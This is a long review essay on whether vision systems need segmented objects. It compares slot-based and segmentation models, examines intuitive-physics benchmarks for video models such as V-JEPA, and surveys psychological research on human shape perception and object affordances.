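*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary segmentation models already do what slots were meant to do. It compares the two approaches on MOVi-E, a set of synthetic scenes that each contain 11 to 23 scanned objects. The best slot method, FT-Dinosaur, had a mean best overlap of 29.9. HQES, a segmentation model trained on about 151,000 labelled images, scored 63.8, and the original SAM scored 69.7. Neither segmentation model had trained on these scenes.

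The comparison is uneven because HQES and SAM learned from outlines and the slot methods did not. Rubinstein and colleagues answer that researchers have no good reason to insist on learning from unlabelled still images, since infants also get motion and depth. This is fair if the aim is a useful system, but motion doesn't give infants outlines drawn by someone else, so the result is weak evidence about how a learner could find objects for itself.

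The second experiment tested whether separating objects helps a classifier when the background is misleading. The system cuts out each segmented object, places it on plain grey, crops it and encodes it separately with CLIP, a network that matches images to text labels. It then chooses one cut-out and classifies it. The slot version follows the same procedure with FT-Dinosaur's masks, so the test compares masks, not the contents of slots. ImageNet-D, ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds are sets of images with backgrounds that tend to mislead classifiers. The table shows accuracy in per cent, which for Waterbirds is measured on the worst-scoring group of images.

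| Masks | How the system chose the cut-out | ImageNet-D | ImageNet-9 | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.6 | 91.9 | 83.6 |
| FT-Dinosaur | Classifier certainty | 52.4 | 84.0 | 83.8 |
| FT-Dinosaur | True label | 57.7 | 93.8 | 92.1 |
| HQES | Classifier certainty | 60.4 | 88.6 | 86.8 |
| HQES | True label | 68.0 | 95.2 | 96.0 |

HQES masks beat FT-Dinosaur masks in every matched comparison. With a stronger image encoder, the scores on ImageNet-D rose to 78.5 and 71.5. But these results depend on choosing the cut-out for which the classifier gave the correct label the highest probability, and a system in use would not have the correct label. Rubinstein and colleagues present this as a way to measure the masks, not as a practical method. When the system instead chose the cut-out that a group of classifiers was most certain about, the gains shrank, and on ImageNet-9 both kinds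 of mask did worse than no mask. A mask can separate a bird from a pond without showing that the bird is the subject of the picture.

In *Lost in the Slots*, Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) tested the contents of slots as well as their masks. They connected visual features to language models and trained the combinations to answer questions about images. Some versions received slots from one of four slot methods, and others received the full grid of patch features that the slots were made from. With Vicuna-7B as the language model and features from the vision network DINOv2, the full grid scored 86.8 on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there. The three slot methods built on the same features scored between 82.3 and 82.6. On RefCOCO, where the model has to locate an object from a description, the full grid scored 67.4 and the slot methods scored between 35.5 and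 45.1. Raising the number of slots in the slot method FT-Dinosaur from 7 to 144 improved its POPE score by less than a point.

Slots could do badly because they divide the scene in the wrong places or because they lose information about what they contain. To separate these two causes, Dev and colleagues kept FT-Dinosaur's masks but replaced the contents of each slot with a plain average of the patch features under its mask. The accuracy of a simple classifier that names the object in each slot rose from 49.1% to 61.2%, so much of the loss came from the encoding. The same swap barely changed accuracy for DINOSAUR, which suggests that slots don't have to lose this information.

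They could then compare the two methods' masks while holding the kind of content fixed. FT-Dinosaur segments better than DINOSAUR, and its masks led to better answers on all three question-answering tests, though by only 0.6 points on POPE. The comparison of whole systems is weaker evidence that segmentation helps a later task, because masks and features change together.

Dev and colleagues also found that the full grid already holds a good deal of information about objects. A simple classifier, trained on labelled images, judged from the features of two patches whether they belonged to the same object. It was right 79.2% of the time for small objects, against 69.8% for FT-Dinosaur's slots, though the slots did better for large ones (75.4% against 71.1%). The labelled training gave the grid an advantage. Still, slots give only one division of the image, while the classifier's scores are graded,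 so a program can set a high threshold to separate small things and a low one to join the parts of large things.

### When the same pixels can be one thing or two

A single division of an image is a problem because the right division depends on the purpose. A model can outline a logo printed on a mug almost perfectly if the logo has crisp edges and a single colour. A designer who wants to recolour the logo needs that mask, but nobody can pick up the logo without the mug. The lid of a travel mug moves with the mug when someone carries it and separately when someone unscrews the lid. A waiter clears a plate and its leftovers as one load, but the food slides off on its own if the plate tilts.

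Even an IoU of 1 would not show that any of these masks covers a single object, because IoU measures how well a mask matches an outline that somebody has already chosen. Annotators could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether "mirror" includes the frame. *SAM 3* therefore uses three people's annotations of each picture in its main test and scores each prediction against whichever annotation it fits best. This is sensible for photo editing, where either answer may be useful, but a mirror and its frame usually come off a wall together.

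A text prompt can narrow the choice of mask, since "lid" and "travel mug" refer to different regions. This helps only if the user already knows which object or part the task requires. A robot planning to pour from the mug needs to know whether the lid is a separate part that it must remove first, and a robot planning to grip the mug may need a mask of the handle alone.

The Spelke object might be a better standard for predicting motion. It is a group of surfaces that move together when pushed, regardless of category. By this standard, the logo belongs to the mug. Whether the food belongs to the plate is less clear, because a gentle push moves them together, while a sharp jerk can leave the food behind. SpelkeBench, a benchmark built on this idea, includes SAM 2 in its comparisons.

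### Coarser masks and human predictions

A mask's purpose also affects how closely it should follow an object's edge. Video games often draw an object with a detailed surface but calculate its collisions with a much simpler body. Li and colleagues (2023) found experimental evidence that people use simplified bodies too. *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues, 2026) uses data from those experiments to examine when segmentation models produce similar shapes.

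In the main experiment, 178 people watched videos of one polygon moving towards another that stayed still. The stationary polygon disappeared, and participants pressed a key when they thought the two had collided. The 96 videos formed 48 matched pairs, covering eight shapes and six collision times. Both videos in a pair had the same motion and the same true collision time. In one, the moving polygon was heading for a concave side of the other, with a notch in it, and in the other it was heading for a convex side. The concavity effect is the difference between the two response times:

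Δ = T(convex) − T(concave)

On average, people responded 31.17 milliseconds earlier when the polygon was heading for a concave side (95% confidence interval 22.74 to 39.60), as though they had partly filled in the notch. This difference grew from 20.7 to 53.0 milliseconds as the time to collision increased. In a second experiment, 50 people saw a polygon, then a blank screen, then either the same polygon or one with a small triangle added. They noticed the triangle less often when it lay inside a notch than when it stuck out from a convex part.

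Gizdov and colleagues tested 16 configurations from four families of segmentation model, with 3.7 million to 391 million parameters. They trained each one on 500 artificial polygon images that shared no shapes with the human experiment, and saved copies during training. To get a collision time, each model segmented the still frame before the motion began. A program then slid the two masks together at the true speed and recorded when they first overlapped. The models did not have to estimate motion, so differences in their collision times came from the shapes of their masks.

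Early in training, the masks filled in the notches too much, and the concavity effect was larger than in people. By the end, they followed the notches closely, and the effect was smaller than in people. Each configuration's effect was closest to the human one at a stage in between, when they differed by 0.8 to 14.5 milliseconds. Choosing that stage using data from half the participants and testing it on the other half gave a difference of 5 to 8 milliseconds for the best configuration in each family. Larger models tended to reach this stage sooner, though SegFormer was the only family in which the trend was statistically reliable on its own. The smallest SegFormer model took 202 training steps and the largest took 102.

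The agreement in timing is less surprising than it seems, because if a model's effect starts above the human value and ends below it, it will pass through that value at some point. But this does not guarantee the order in which the models learned the shape. Convex corners became sharp first, while notches stayed partly filled. The models also missed additions inside notches more often than additions to convex parts, as people did. Gizdov and colleagues did not use the second experiment's results to choose the training stage, but they did use them to set the threshold for counting a change as noticed.

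Gizdov and colleagues add that simple geometric smoothing of the true masks fits people as well as the networks do. The best operation, morphological closing, fills notches that are too narrow for a disc of a chosen size. It came within 1.6 milliseconds of the human effect, while completely filling every notch missed by 412.8 milliseconds, so people seem to smooth shapes only partly. The smoothing operations started from perfect masks, and their strength was fitted to the human responses. Gizdov and colleagues therefore value the networks for showing how such shapes could arise in a system that is only learning to segment, and do not claim that the networks describe people better.

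These results also do not show that coarse masks predict collisions more accurately. The true collision time was the same for both videos in a pair, so the 31-millisecond difference is an error. A simplified shape may be worth that error if it saves effort. A rough cylinder may be good enough for predicting when a rolling mug will hit the wall, but a robot that has to put a finger through the handle needs the gap that a coarse mask would fill in.

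### Masks as inputs to later stages

Defenders of segmentation models can reply that masks were never meant to provide all this information. Mintun and colleagues designed SAM as a component of larger systems, including systems for unforeseen tasks, and later stages can add what the masks lack. *SAM 3D* (2025), from Meta's SAM 3D Team, presents a model that predicts an object's three-dimensional shape, texture and placement from one photograph. In tests on real objects and scenes, people preferred its results to those of recent alternatives by at least five to one. Such a model can supply a plausible back for the mug, one of the things Shanahan and colleagues said an outline leaves out, but it doesn't give the mug's weight or show whether the lid is screwed on. Meta's July 2026 post *Reimagining Independence* describes work at the University of Pittsburgh that uses the company's vision models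 in assistive robotics.

A later stage can also send requests back to the segmentation model. In SAM 3 Agent, a language model receives a question, such as which object in the picture someone uses to guide a horse. It proposes a noun phrase, passes it to SAM 3, inspects the resulting masks and tries again if they look wrong. On a test of questions that require reasoning, the best version scored 77.0, against 65.0 for the best earlier system. However, the language model checks the masks against the question, not against how the objects behave.

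The reply is persuasive as long as the later stage can get the unit it needs. SAM's three candidate masks help, because a program that models physics or grasping could choose among them or request a different one. Suppose a mask covers a mug and its saucer as one object, but the saucer stays behind when a robot lifts the mug. The program could mark a point on the saucer as excluded and get back a mask of the mug alone. The Segment Anything models already accept this kind of correction, but choosing the point requires another component that can predict how the mug and saucer should move and compare that with what happened.

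## Predicting physical events without being given objects

Engineers can test whether a network can learn how objects such as mugs and saucers move without being given segmentation masks. If knowing how objects behave depends on segmenting surfaces, a network trained on plain video should either predict physical events poorly or learn on its own where the objects are.

Early comparisons favoured models that were given the objects. In *Physion*, Bear, Wang and colleagues (2021) made short simulated videos of eight kinds of event, such as stacks toppling, balls rolling and cloth draping over a block. Each video had one red object and one yellow one. After watching the first 1.5 seconds, people and models had to predict whether the two would touch before everything came to rest. People were right 71% of the time.

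Some models received the simulator's record of the scene, which describes each object as a set of particles with known positions. These models matched human accuracy on many of the events, and none of the models that worked from pixels came close to human accuracy. According to the survey *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), pixel models with object-centric representations scored about 55% to 65% and those without scored about 45% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

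Bear and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck was extracting a physical description of the scene from the images. That is a bigger problem than segmentation, because the particle record also gave the models each object's depth, exact shape and hidden far side. The best results from pixels came from networks that had first learned to label photographs and had no separate code for each object, so separate objects don't explain those results either. Bear and colleagues count these networks among the models "encouraged to learn about objects", which stretches the term. Even these networks probably weren't simulating the events, since adding their predictions about the unseen part of the video did not improve their answers.

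### Learning physics from supplied objects

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, made a more closely matched comparison. Their system, PLATO, processes a video as follows:

1. The simulator supplies a mask for every object in every frame. The masks keep the same order throughout the video, so PLATO also knows which object is which from one frame to the next.
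2. A perception network compresses each masked object into a code of 16 numbers. It has learned to do this by rebuilding the object's image from its code. There is room for eight objects.
3. A dynamics network takes all the codes so far, computes how the objects affect one another, and predicts every object's code in the next frame.

A decoder turns the predicted and actual codes back into images. PLATO's surprise is the squared difference between these images, added up over the video. The "flat" comparison system had the same parts but used a single code for the whole scene. In its larger version, that code had 128 numbers, as many as PLATO's eight codes combined. Both systems learned from 300,000 two-second videos of simulated balls, blocks, ramps and containers, none of which showed the test events.

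The team made the impossible test videos by joining the beginning of one possible video to the end of another. Within each set of four, the possible and impossible videos therefore contain the same frames and the same pairs of neighbouring frames. A model can tell them apart only by tracking events over a longer stretch. The table gives accuracy on 5,000 such sets per concept, averaged over five training runs. Chance is 0.5.

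| Concept | Example of an impossible event | PLATO | Larger flat system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A ball passes behind two pillars without appearing between them | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Directional inertia | A ball hits a block at an angle and returns the way it came | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Solidity | A block drops through the bottom of a container | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Object persistence | A plank falls flat on the spot where an object stood | 0.68 | 0.51 |
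| Unchangeableness | Objects swap places behind a curtain | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The flat system's chance performance on solidity fits the argument from solidity, since the system had one code for everything and solidity is a principle about two things. But PLATO had masks, tracking and separate codes, while the flat system had none of them, so the comparison cannot show which of these helped. Piloto and colleagues point to earlier work in which a model received masks but did not process objects separately, and still failed. Supplying objects wasn't enough by itself either, because PLATO showed no surprise effect until its dynamics network was trained.

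The flat system's scores also varied widely between runs. On directional inertia, their standard deviation was 0.20, compared with 0.02 for PLATO, which suggests that some runs did well without separate objects. In preliminary experiments, the gap between the two systems shrank considerably when the training videos looked more like the test videos. Piloto and colleagues suspect that separate codes act as a regulariser, a constraint that helps a network learn rules that apply to new scenes. PLATO did generalise well to another group's videos, which included rabbits and bowling pins, scoring between 0.77 and 0.97 without retraining.

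If this explanation is right, representing objects separately makes physics easier to learn from a limited range of examples, though a network trained on enough varied video might manage without it. PLATO's dynamics network needed only 28 hours of video, but its perception network had already trained on the full set, so the data advantage is a little smaller than it looks.

### Predicting hidden features instead of objects

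Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested a design that receives no masks, tracking or list of objects. V-JEPA learns by filling in missing parts of ordinary videos, such as cookery tutorials and clips of people playing sport. It takes a three-second clip of 16 frames and cuts it into 1,568 small blocks, each 16 pixels square and two frames deep. During training, a program hides large regions of the picture for the whole clip, and the network adjusts itself to reduce this error:

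Error = ‖p(f(visible)) − g(hidden)‖₁

The encoder f turns the visible blocks into feature vectors, and the predictor p uses these to guess the features of the hidden blocks. A second encoder, g, sees the full clip and supplies the features that p should have predicted. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. Training does not adjust g directly. After each step, its weights move slightly towards those of f:

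g ← αg + (1 − α)f

With α close to 1, g changes slowly. This helps prevent a useless solution in which the encoders give every block the same features and the error falls to zero. Because V-JEPA predicts features rather than pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact pattern of glints on a glazed mug.

To measure surprise, the experimenters hide the later frames of a short window instead:

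eₜ = ‖p(f(earlier frames)) − g(later frames)‖₁

They slide the window forward two frames at a time and average the errors over the video. This average is the E in the score S = E(impossible) − E(possible).

Suppose a mug slides behind a cereal box and someone then lifts the box. In the possible video the mug is still there, and in the impossible one it is gone. Suppose also that the network's errors over three windows of the possible video are 0.55, 0.57 and 0.56. The first two errors are the same in the impossible video, because the videos don't differ until the box is lifted, but the third is 0.59. The average error is 0.56 for the possible video and 0.57 for the impossible one, so S is 0.01 and the network passes.

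These figures are invented but typical. On one benchmark's videos about object permanence, the average errors were about 0.56 and 0.57, and the mean difference within a pair was 0.008. The average error varied more than that between videos, with standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.016, so without pairing, a cluttered scene could easily be mistaken for an impossible one. Garrido and colleagues found that the largest error in a video works better than the average for judging single videos, because one strange moment stands out.

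Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, built the benchmark from matched sets of four videos. In a typical set, a screen rises in front of one or two objects and then drops. The number of objects stays the same in the two possible videos. In the two impossible videos, it changes from one to two or from two to one, using exactly the same frames as the possible ones. Riochet and colleagues supplied masks as an optional aid but shuffled their order in every frame, because they regarded tracking which object is which as part of the problem. A fixed mask order like PLATO's would have solved that part in advance.

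V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on IntPhys. It scored 66% on GRASP, another simulated benchmark, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed events. A model that predicts pixels and two large language models that accept video did only slightly better than untrained networks. On the hidden IntPhys test set, Garrido and colleagues also compared V-JEPA with people and with an earlier model that used masks. The table gives the percentage of pairs each got wrong.

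| Concept | V-JEPA, no masks | Earlier model with masks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.3 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| Shape constancy | 0.0 | 21.0 | 14.5 |
| Continuity | 0.1 | 41.0 | 30.0 |

These results are good evidence that a network can tell possible from impossible events, at least in simple scenes, without receiving masks. They don't show that masks hurt performance, since the two models also differed in design and training. The result did not depend on a vast amount of video. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique tutorial video, repeated many times, still scored above 70% on every IntPhys concept.

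V-JEPA did worst on some principles that involve two objects. A smaller version was no better than untrained networks on solidity and collision in GRASP, or on solidity in InfLevel-lab. Someone who thinks physical prediction presupposes segmentation could attribute these failures to the lack of separate objects, although that smaller version scored 98% on support, which also involves two objects. The InfLevel-lab test is also difficult because the model must remember an earlier clip that shows how a container has been altered. Garrido and colleagues also suggest other causes, including a low frame rate, few collisions in the training videos, and the model's inability to act on objects.

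### Longer occlusions and more realistic scenes

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark of 1,416 photorealistic videos, each about ten seconds long. In every video, something blocks the view of an object or the camera moves so that the object is out of sight. The events test permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability, the principle that objects keep their shape and structure. The table compares accuracy on the two benchmarks in per cent. V-JEPA 2 is the successor to V-JEPA, and engineers also use it to plan robot movements. Cosmos is a video predictor from Nvidia.

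| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | – | 96.4 |

The models' scores are, if anything, too high, because Bordes and colleagues usually tried about a dozen settings and reported the best result. The models' poor performance seems to be due more to limited memory than to realistic scenery. Objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks, and V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, so an object may have disappeared before the segment being processed begins. Even on the easiest videos, which have simple surroundings and brightly coloured shapes, V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 scored only 52% and 54%.

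Another possibility is that the models learned from the wrong kind of video. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. In the same study, V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%, and a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%. The paper suggests that video alone may be insufficient and that children also learn from their own movements.

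This experiment is weak evidence for that claim, which may still be true. Every model scored close to chance, so the test cannot show whether models learn more physics from one kind of video than from another. The recordings also cover only a small part of what a child sees, as the paper acknowledges.

### How long a hidden object lasts

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined V-JEPA 2's predictions step by step because a benchmark score doesn't show when a model loses track of an object. They rendered a ball moving across a textured background, then hid the strip it was travelling along. They made two versions of what happened next, identical outside the strip. The ball kept going in one and vanished in the other. V-JEPA 2's predictor filled in the features of the strip, and the experimenters checked which version the result resembled more.

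For the middle of three model sizes, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes at the moment the ball disappeared, but in none at the next step, 0.27 seconds later. The result was better for a stationary ball, averaging 41% from about half a second onwards. Copying the last visible features would have scored 97% to 98%.

The predictor was not using information about the ball that the encoder had kept. A simple classifier could tell with 100% accuracy from the encoder's features whether the ball was present. When a ball went into a box that then closed, the features revealed the contents with at least 91% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. Yet when Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's classifier to the predictor's output, it found the ball in only 2% of scenes half a second after the box had closed.

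The experimenters suspect that V-JEPA's training encourages this. Training hides the same region in every frame and leaves its surroundings visible, so the predictor can often fill the gap using the rest of the same frame and has little need for earlier ones. The amount of visible context matters. When the experimenters also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, as in the original training, the middle-sized model kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, though the other two sizes still lost it almost at once.

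More training can largely fix the problem. After 3,000 extra steps on simulated balls in boxes that updated only the predictor, the share of correct predictions about a boxed ball rose from 5% to 100%. The network still received no object outlines, although the program that chose which blocks to hide had the box's location. Another version, trained on ordinary video with regions hidden from some point until the end of the clip, kept track of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 seconds. After that, it mostly predicted that the ball was still where it was last visible.

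These results are evidence against blaming V-JEPA's failures on a lack of separate objects, because a change in training improved its memory without giving it separate objects. Memory alone has a harder time explaining why Cosmos kept track of a stationary hidden ball for over two seconds but lost track of a ball inside a moving box. V-JEPA 2 also failed with the moving box. Expecting the ball to move with the box requires some link between the two, as does expecting coffee to move with its mug.

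The experiment also casts doubt on whether a higher benchmark score shows that a model has learned object permanence. Training with boxes raised V-JEPA 2's accuracy on IntPhys, which includes tests of permanence, from 84.2% to 93.3%. Similar training without boxes raised it as much, but did not teach the model the expectation that Xie and Alanwar measured, that a ball in a box continues to exist.

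### Whether prediction error measures surprise

Another problem is that the surprise score can depend on how much of the frame it covers. Xu and Cai's local and whole-frame scores often disagreed. In one pair of videos, the error for the impossible video was 0.0691 higher than for the possible one at the violation, but 0.0169 lower over the whole frame.

The choice of score can change the conclusion about a model. When the score counted only the relevant patches, accuracy on continuity fell from about 80% to 54% for a V-JEPA model trained on the recordings from three children, but rose from about 68% to 73% for a much larger V-JEPA model. Local scores aren't always more trustworthy, though. If an object moves in the possible video and is missing from the impossible one, the possible video may be harder to predict simply because of the motion.

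In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) designed a test that separates the physics of an event from its motion. A sphere falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, and then either stops at platform height or keeps falling. Physically, it can stop only on the platform and keep falling only through the gap. A model that reacts to physics should therefore have a higher prediction error for falling than for stopping when there is a platform, and the reverse when there is a gap.

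Across 256 variations, V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the sphere stopped, both over the gap and on the platform. This was correct over the gap but not on the platform, where a sphere passing through solid material should have produced more error than one coming to rest. Hristov and colleagues then chose a fixed error threshold on separate scenes and used it to label single videos. It wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible events as impossible, including every sphere that landed on the platform and stayed there. In another experiment, repeating a single frame for a whole clip raised the average error, although such a clip shows nothing impossible.

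This does not overturn the IntPhys results. In IntPhys, each ending occurs in both a possible and an impossible video, so a model that always found one ending harder to predict would be right only half the time. A model could also detect an object vanishing in plain view as an abrupt visual change, without representing objects, but V-JEPA did almost as well when a screen hid the change. But the sphere experiment shows that a model can pass such tests even if its score does not track physical possibility in general.

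Hristov and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's features, without using the score. It distinguished possible from impossible IntPhys 2 events with about 58% accuracy, compared with 49% for a classifier trained on a pixel-predicting model's features. V-JEPA 2's features therefore contain some of the relevant information, but a simple classifier can't recover much of it.

### Predicting the outcome from one frame

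Anyone can watch what a video generator predicts, so there is no need for a surprise score. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 generators pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a box sticks out over the edge of a desk, just far enough to fall in one picture and not quite far enough in the other. A model has to predict both outcomes correctly, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

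The best generator, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3%. On the simulated half of the test, no generator scored above 5.3%. Scores can fall this far below chance because a model that always shows the box falling gets every pair wrong. The scoring was also strict, since two AI judges had to agree that each video showed the correct outcome, and unclear videos counted as failures.

A second test placed the object at four equally spaced positions, with the tipping point between the middle two. When the object moved from one position to the next, the generators changed their prediction about as often whether or not the step crossed the tipping point. A language model given the same pictures and answering in words did much better, changing its answer in 61% of the steps that crossed the tipping point and 15% of those that didn't. The pictures therefore contained enough information to predict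 the outcome.

The generators had difficulty predicting the outcome as well as drawing it. When Luo and colleagues told them what would happen, the best score rose to 73.7%. An AI agent that wrote code to measure the objects in the picture came closest to the true tipping point. Running its measurements through a physics engine changed only 4 of its 761 predictions, so the physics was easy once the agent knew where the edges were. Bear and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion five years earlier, when models given the simulator's record beat those working from pixels.

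These findings support measuring the scene accurately, but not necessarily dividing it into objects first. A generator might separate the box from the desk correctly and still misjudge the overhang by a few millimetres. Physical information can also reach a network in forms other than masks. *Time-JEPA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) continued V-JEPA 2.1's training with measurements such as vehicle speed and the positions of robot joints. On robot videos from familiar camera views, a classifier-like readout could then explain 73% of the variation in the robot's state, compared with 42% after the same training without measurements. The measurements described the robots and not the objects they handled, so this result gives little evidence about whether the network would handle a mug any better.

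### Looking for objects inside the network

V-JEPA's success shows that engineers don't need to supply masks, but the network may still single out objects internally. Related models provide some evidence of this. *LeJEPA* (2025) describes a network that learns image features without labels. Its attention maps, which record how strongly it weighs each part of a picture, can serve as rough masks. Keeping only the strongly weighted parts picks out foreground objects and follows them from frame to frame. This limited form of segmentation separates foreground from background, but would not distinguish a mug from its saucer.

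DINOv2's features go further, since the classifier that Dev and colleagues trained on them could usually tell whether two patches belonged to the same object. But a network may contain information that it never uses. For example, V-JEPA 2 encodes the presence of the ball in the closed box, but its predictor doesn't use that information. The classifier that detected the ball also didn't show which patches V-JEPA 2 groups together as the ball.

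For a better test, experimenters could look in V-JEPA's features for information about which patches belong together, remove it while leaving the rest as intact as possible, and measure the network's responses to impossible events again. If the network no longer distinguished impossible events from possible ones, it was probably relying on a segmentation of its own. If its responses didn't change, the case for internal segmentation would be much weaker. Experimenters could also impose a small motion on one point of the mug and check whether the model predicts that the handle will move too.

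Until someone does this, the machine evidence does little to support or weaken the conceptual claim. V-JEPA would be a counterexample only if it understood a principle such as solidity without distinguishing one thing from another. Neither has been shown so far. Its best results are on whether things persist and keep their shape, while its results on solidity are close to chance.

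## Seeing what can be done with an object

A network could outline a mug exactly and predict that the mug will still be there when someone lifts the cereal box, but still not provide what a robot needs to pick the mug up. The robot also has to find a place where its fingers fit and judge how hard to squeeze. Rutar and colleagues do not consider a region an understood object if it affords no action.

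The Moon is a difficult case for this view. People pick it out easily and astronomers understand it well, although no one can push or lift it and very few people have looked behind it. A defender could reply that people can look at the Moon and navigate by it, but every visible region can be looked at, so if looking counts as an affordance, the claim no longer rules anything out. The claim works better if it is about agents rather than each object they understand. People may understand the Moon by extending what they learned from stones and balls, which an agent that had never seen a possible action in any object could not do.

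### Affordances as relations

James Gibson coined the term "affordance" for what the surroundings offer an animal, for good or ill, and developed the idea in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). A firm, level surface at knee height affords sitting, and a cliff edge affords falling. Knee height varies, so a chair that affords sitting to an adult may afford only climbing to a toddler. Gibson still thought affordances were real and didn't depend on the animal's needs at the moment, so a postbox affords posting letters even when a passer-by has nothing to post.

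Gibson also held, more controversially, that animals perceive affordances directly. On this view, a person can see that a stone would fit the hand and fly well without working out what kind of stone it is. Some affordances don't involve an object. A floor affords walking, and a doorway, which is only a gap between surfaces, affords passing through. If he was right, an agent doesn't have to segment and recognise a thing before seeing what can be done with it.

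Readers of Gibson have disagreed about whether an affordance belongs to the environment or to the animal. Anthony Chemero's *An Outline of a Theory of Affordances* (2003) proposes that an affordance is a relation between features of a situation and the abilities of an organism. Being taller than someone is a similar kind of relation, since nobody could find out that Ann is taller than Bob by examining Ann alone. *Bridging the Theories of Affordances and Limb Apraxia* (Pellicano, Borghi and Binkofski, 2017) uses much the same definition in research on a disorder of skilled movement.

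In 1984, William Warren showed that tall and short people alike judge a step climbable if it is no higher than about 88% of their leg length. Chemero chose abilities over body size because he took leg length to be a convenient stand-in for ability. Someone with long legs and stiff hips may not manage a step that a shorter, more supple person can. People can also have an ability and still fail now and then, so a mug affords lifting even to someone who occasionally drops one.

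In a simplified notation, the relation has three places:

Affords(object, agent, action)

A mug 8 cm across with a handle 1 cm thick illustrates the difference between an adult hand and the robot gripper from the coffee example, which opens to 4 cm and has two broad, flat fingers.

| Action | Adult hand | Gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Close around the body | Yes | No, the body is too wide |
| Pinch the handle | Yes | Yes |
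| Put a finger through the handle | Yes | No, the fingers are too broad |

The mug is the same in both columns. Filling it with very hot coffee would change the first answer for most people, though they could still use the handle.

### Whether a handle prepares the hand

If people see affordances whenever they see objects, seeing a mug should affect how their hands respond even when they don't plan to lift it. Tucker and Ellis tested this in 1998 with pictures of household objects, some upright and some upside down, with the handle pointing left or right. Participants pressed a key with one hand for upright objects and the other for upside-down ones, so the direction of the handle was irrelevant to the task. They still responded faster when the handle pointed towards the hand they had to use.

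Tucker and Ellis drew a narrower conclusion than some later writers. *On the Temporal Dynamics of Tool Use* points out that they did not claim that seeing a tool automatically brings its function to mind. Ellis and others later said that the effect fitted better with structural affordances (how to grasp a shape) than with functional ones (how to use the object).

The effect is also small. *A meta-analysis of the object-based compatibility effect* (2019) combined 88 independent results from 2,359 participants and estimated an effect size of 0.106. The estimate was reliably above zero (z = 5.44), but a single experiment could easily fail to detect an effect this small.

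The effect of a handle's position on response speed may not involve grasping. People respond faster when a stimulus and the correct key are on the same side, even if the stimulus is a plain shape and its position doesn't matter. *Dissociating between object affordances and spatial compatibility effects using early response components* sets out the objection that a handle might simply draw attention to the side it sticks out on. If so, a lopsided shape that nobody could grasp should speed responses as much as a handle does.

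In *Is there a lower visual field advantage for object affordances?*, Warman, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore repeated the test while controlling for spatial compatibility. Their 68 participants judged whether objects were upright or inverted and, in separate blocks, whether they were red or green. Responses were not significantly faster when the handle matched the hand. A table in a correction by Scerrati, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2021) lists earlier tests with null or reversed effects, including one in which 54 people judged the colours of beer mugs and teapots. *Stable and variable affordances are both automatic and flexible*, a review, cites a failed replication as one reason to doubt that objects activate affordances automatically.

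Some evidence counts against a purely spatial explanation. In *Spatial stimulus-response compatibility and affordance effects*, Ambrosecchia, Marino and colleagues (2015) had people practise responding on the side opposite to a stimulus, then tested them with handled objects. If the handle effect were only spatial, this practice should carry over to it. They concluded that the spatial and handle effects have different mechanisms.

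An experiment without left and right responses avoids the problem more directly. In *Micro-affordance*, Ellis and Tucker had participants look at real objects while responding to a sound with either a power grip, which uses the whole hand, or a precision grip, which uses finger and thumb. Responses depended on whether the required grip matched the one the object would normally need. A protruding handle can't explain this result, but size might, because objects that need a power grip are usually larger, and people might associate a large object with a large grip without preparing to grasp it.

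Even if seeing an object prepares the hand to use it, this may happen after the viewer has picked the object out. Yamani, Ariga and Yamada (2016), in *Object Affordances Potentiate Responses but Do Not Guide Attentional Prioritization*, had people search for a coffee cup whose handle pointed one way among cups whose handles pointed the other way. People responded faster when the handle of the cup they were looking for matched the hand they responded with. But each additional cup slowed the search by about the same amount whether or not the handle matched the hand, so the match did not help people find the cup. These experiments give little support to the idea that affordances help divide up a scene.

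### Action, recognition and boundaries

Experiments on recognition provide better evidence that action and perception work together. In *The Role of Action Knowledge in Visual Object Recognition*, Helbig, Graf and Kiefer used 72 pairs of photographs of man-made objects. They showed the two pictures in a pair briefly, one after the other, and participants named the second object. Participants were more accurate when people normally handle the two objects in similar ways, as with a nutcracker and a pair of pliers, than when people handle them differently. The experimenters matched the two sets of pairs for visual similarity, similarity of meaning, and the length and frequency of the objects' names, and checked that the second objects were equally easy to name after a picture of an animal.

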